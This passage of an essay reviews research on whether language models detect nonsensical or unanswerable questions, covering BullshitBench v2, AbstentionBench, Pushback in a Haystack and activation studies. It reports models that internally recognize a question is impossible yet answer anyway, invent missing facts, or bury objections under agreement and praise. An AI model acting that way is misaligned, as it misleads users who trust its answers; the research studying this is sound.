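A model may recognize that a question is senseless and still try to be useful. The blog article *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique* points out that the benchmark's grading instructions count this as a failure and give 0 points to a model that reinterprets the nonsense as a metaphor and then answers. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash told a user that "fiduciary intensity" was not a standard legal term, then defined it and built a scoring system around it. All three judges gave the answer 0.

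In the critique's search of 3,242 answers with failing grades, about 6% contained a phrase such as "nonsensical" or "not a real concept". In other answers, the model may have noticed the nonsense without mentioning it, which a search can't reveal. But giving 1 point to each answer that contained such a phrase would raise any developer's average score by at most 0.06. Anthropic's average was 1.35 and OpenAI's was 0.77, so these answers can't explain much of the gap.

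The strict grading is reasonable if the aim is to protect users, because someone who receives a detailed method for measuring fiduciary intensity may use it, whatever the opening sentence said. The chart titles on the benchmark's website are less reasonable, because they call the results "detection rates" when the grades measure how clearly a model objects.

The critique compared 25 models at different reasoning levels and found that longer reasoning raised the scores of 8, lowered those of 11 and made no significant difference to 6. Arena suggests that reasoning training may teach models to solve whatever problem they receive, so they use the extra reasoning to build an answer rather than to check whether the problem makes sense.

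According to the critique, the grading is responsible instead. Reasoning made the answers of models other than Claude longer, and the judges penalize an answer if the rest of it outweighs its objection to the question. But these answers grew by only 155 characters on average, a sentence or two, and such models' answers often run to thousands of characters. The change in length also correlated only modestly with the change in score, at −0.38.

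One pair of answers fits Arena's explanation better. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro replied to a senseless legal question, "There is zero attributable elasticity." With reasoning, it called the question "magnificent" and built an answer from signalling theory and the psychology of litigation. According to the critique, the second answer shows deeper understanding, but a user who read it would be more likely to believe the question made sense.

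### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of questions that a model shouldn't answer directly. It combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 such questions. Some rest on a false premise, while others have no known answer, depend on personal opinion or leave out something essential. For example, nobody can work out a dog's dose from "5mg/kg" without knowing the dog's weight.

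The researchers counted an answer as abstaining if it expressed uncertainty, asked for clarification or pointed out the problem. They also included answerable questions, so a model couldn't do well on every measure by abstaining on every question. Models rarely abstained when they shouldn't have. They more often gave a definite answer to an unanswerable question, and larger Llama models were hardly better at avoiding this mistake.

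Kirichenko and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning by comparing two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasizes. When the researchers removed essential facts from a problem, the reasoning models often made up the missing facts and answered anyway. Letting one of them reason longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but it abstained only as often as before or less often.

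The models often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite final answer. A system prompt, meaning standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question, made both kinds of model abstain more often. This suggests that the models failed to abstain partly because they were reluctant to object, although Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can correct what they see as poor reasoning about uncertainty.

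The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. Most of the questions also make sense. The one about the dog, for example, is clear and important, and lacks only a number. The benchmark therefore measures whether models admit that they can't answer, which is related to detecting nonsense but not the same.

### Ability and disposition

A model that can distinguish senseless questions from sensible ones may still not tell the user about the problem unless asked. If a test checks only the model's answer to a senseless question, a failure could mean either that the model didn't detect the nonsense or that it did but didn't say so.

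*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) took false statements from exam questions and presented them in different ways to seven models in five languages. One version asked directly whether the statement was true. In others, a student mentioned it while asking for search terms, or a professor mentioned it while asking for academic papers. Most models objected less often when the statement was part of a request for help, and less often when the user attributed it to a textbook rather than a friend. The models could often recognize an error but didn't always mention it.

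The models objected in 65% of their answers to the students and professors, but many objections were easy to miss. In 29% of the answers, the model mixed criticism with agreement or praise, and the agreement usually came first. In an experiment with 300 people, the researchers found that such ambiguous answers may fail to correct a reader's mistaken belief.

Studies of activations also suggest that some models detect that a question has no valid answer but answer it anyway. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, gave 11 models impossible mathematical and programming questions, such as one asking for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. A single direction in the activations separated impossible questions from answerable ones before the models began to reply. A randomly chosen impossible question scored higher along this direction than a randomly chosen answerable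 one about 94% of the time. Yet models sometimes gave an ordinary answer to an impossible question, such as 0 for the cotangent.

Du and Hu then steered four of the models along this direction. This changed whether a model pointed out the problem more often than steering in a random direction did, by 33 to 52 percentage points in the clearest cases. The direction was nearly unrelated to the one that models use to refuse harmful requests, so training a model to refuse dangerous questions may not make it more likely to reject impossible ones. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, a 2025 paper on reasoning models, also found internal signs that a problem was unsolvable when the models failed to say so.

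These problems break formal rules of mathematics or programming, and subtler mistakes can be harder to detect. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used 1,000 real questions from Reddit, half of which rested on a false assumption. Researchers asked five small models directly whether each question was sound. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, four models scored between 0.64 and 0.67, and the fifth scored 0.43. A direct question removes much of the pressure to go along with the user, so their failures probably reflected limited ability as well as reluctance to object.

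### Why better objections do not settle the question about metaphor

Wijesiriwardene and colleagues claim that models lack the ability to distinguish meaningful assertions from nonsense. Success on BullshitBench is stronger evidence about this ability than failure is, because a model may accept a senseless question either because it can't detect the problem or because it isn't disposed to point it out, but it can't reliably explain what is wrong with the question unless it has detected the problem. The benchmark has no sensible questions, which leaves some doubt about how selective the best models are. Even so, a rise from 12% to 48% for one developer and a score of 91% for another are hard to reconcile with a general inability.

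GPT-3.5 may have favoured "makes sense" partly because it tended to agree, which training can change. The later gains could therefore mean that models have become better at detecting nonsense, more willing to object to it, or both. BullshitBench can't show how much each contributed.

Neither change would necessarily make a model better at metaphor. To reject the question about the refund policy, a model needs to identify tensile strength as a property of materials such as steel, but it doesn't have to work out what "strength" might mean figuratively. A model that took every word literally might do very well on BullshitBench, where reinterpreting a senseless term as a metaphor and then answering earns no points.

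A better test would include questions such as these:

- How heavy is the burden of proof in a civil trial?
- How many kilograms does the burden of proof weigh in a civil trial?

Both questions describe proof as a load. The first is a sensible question about how convincing the evidence has to be, but the second has no answer. A model that understands the metaphor should answer the first and object to the second. Since "burden of proof" is a stock phrase, researchers would also need pairs built on new metaphors.
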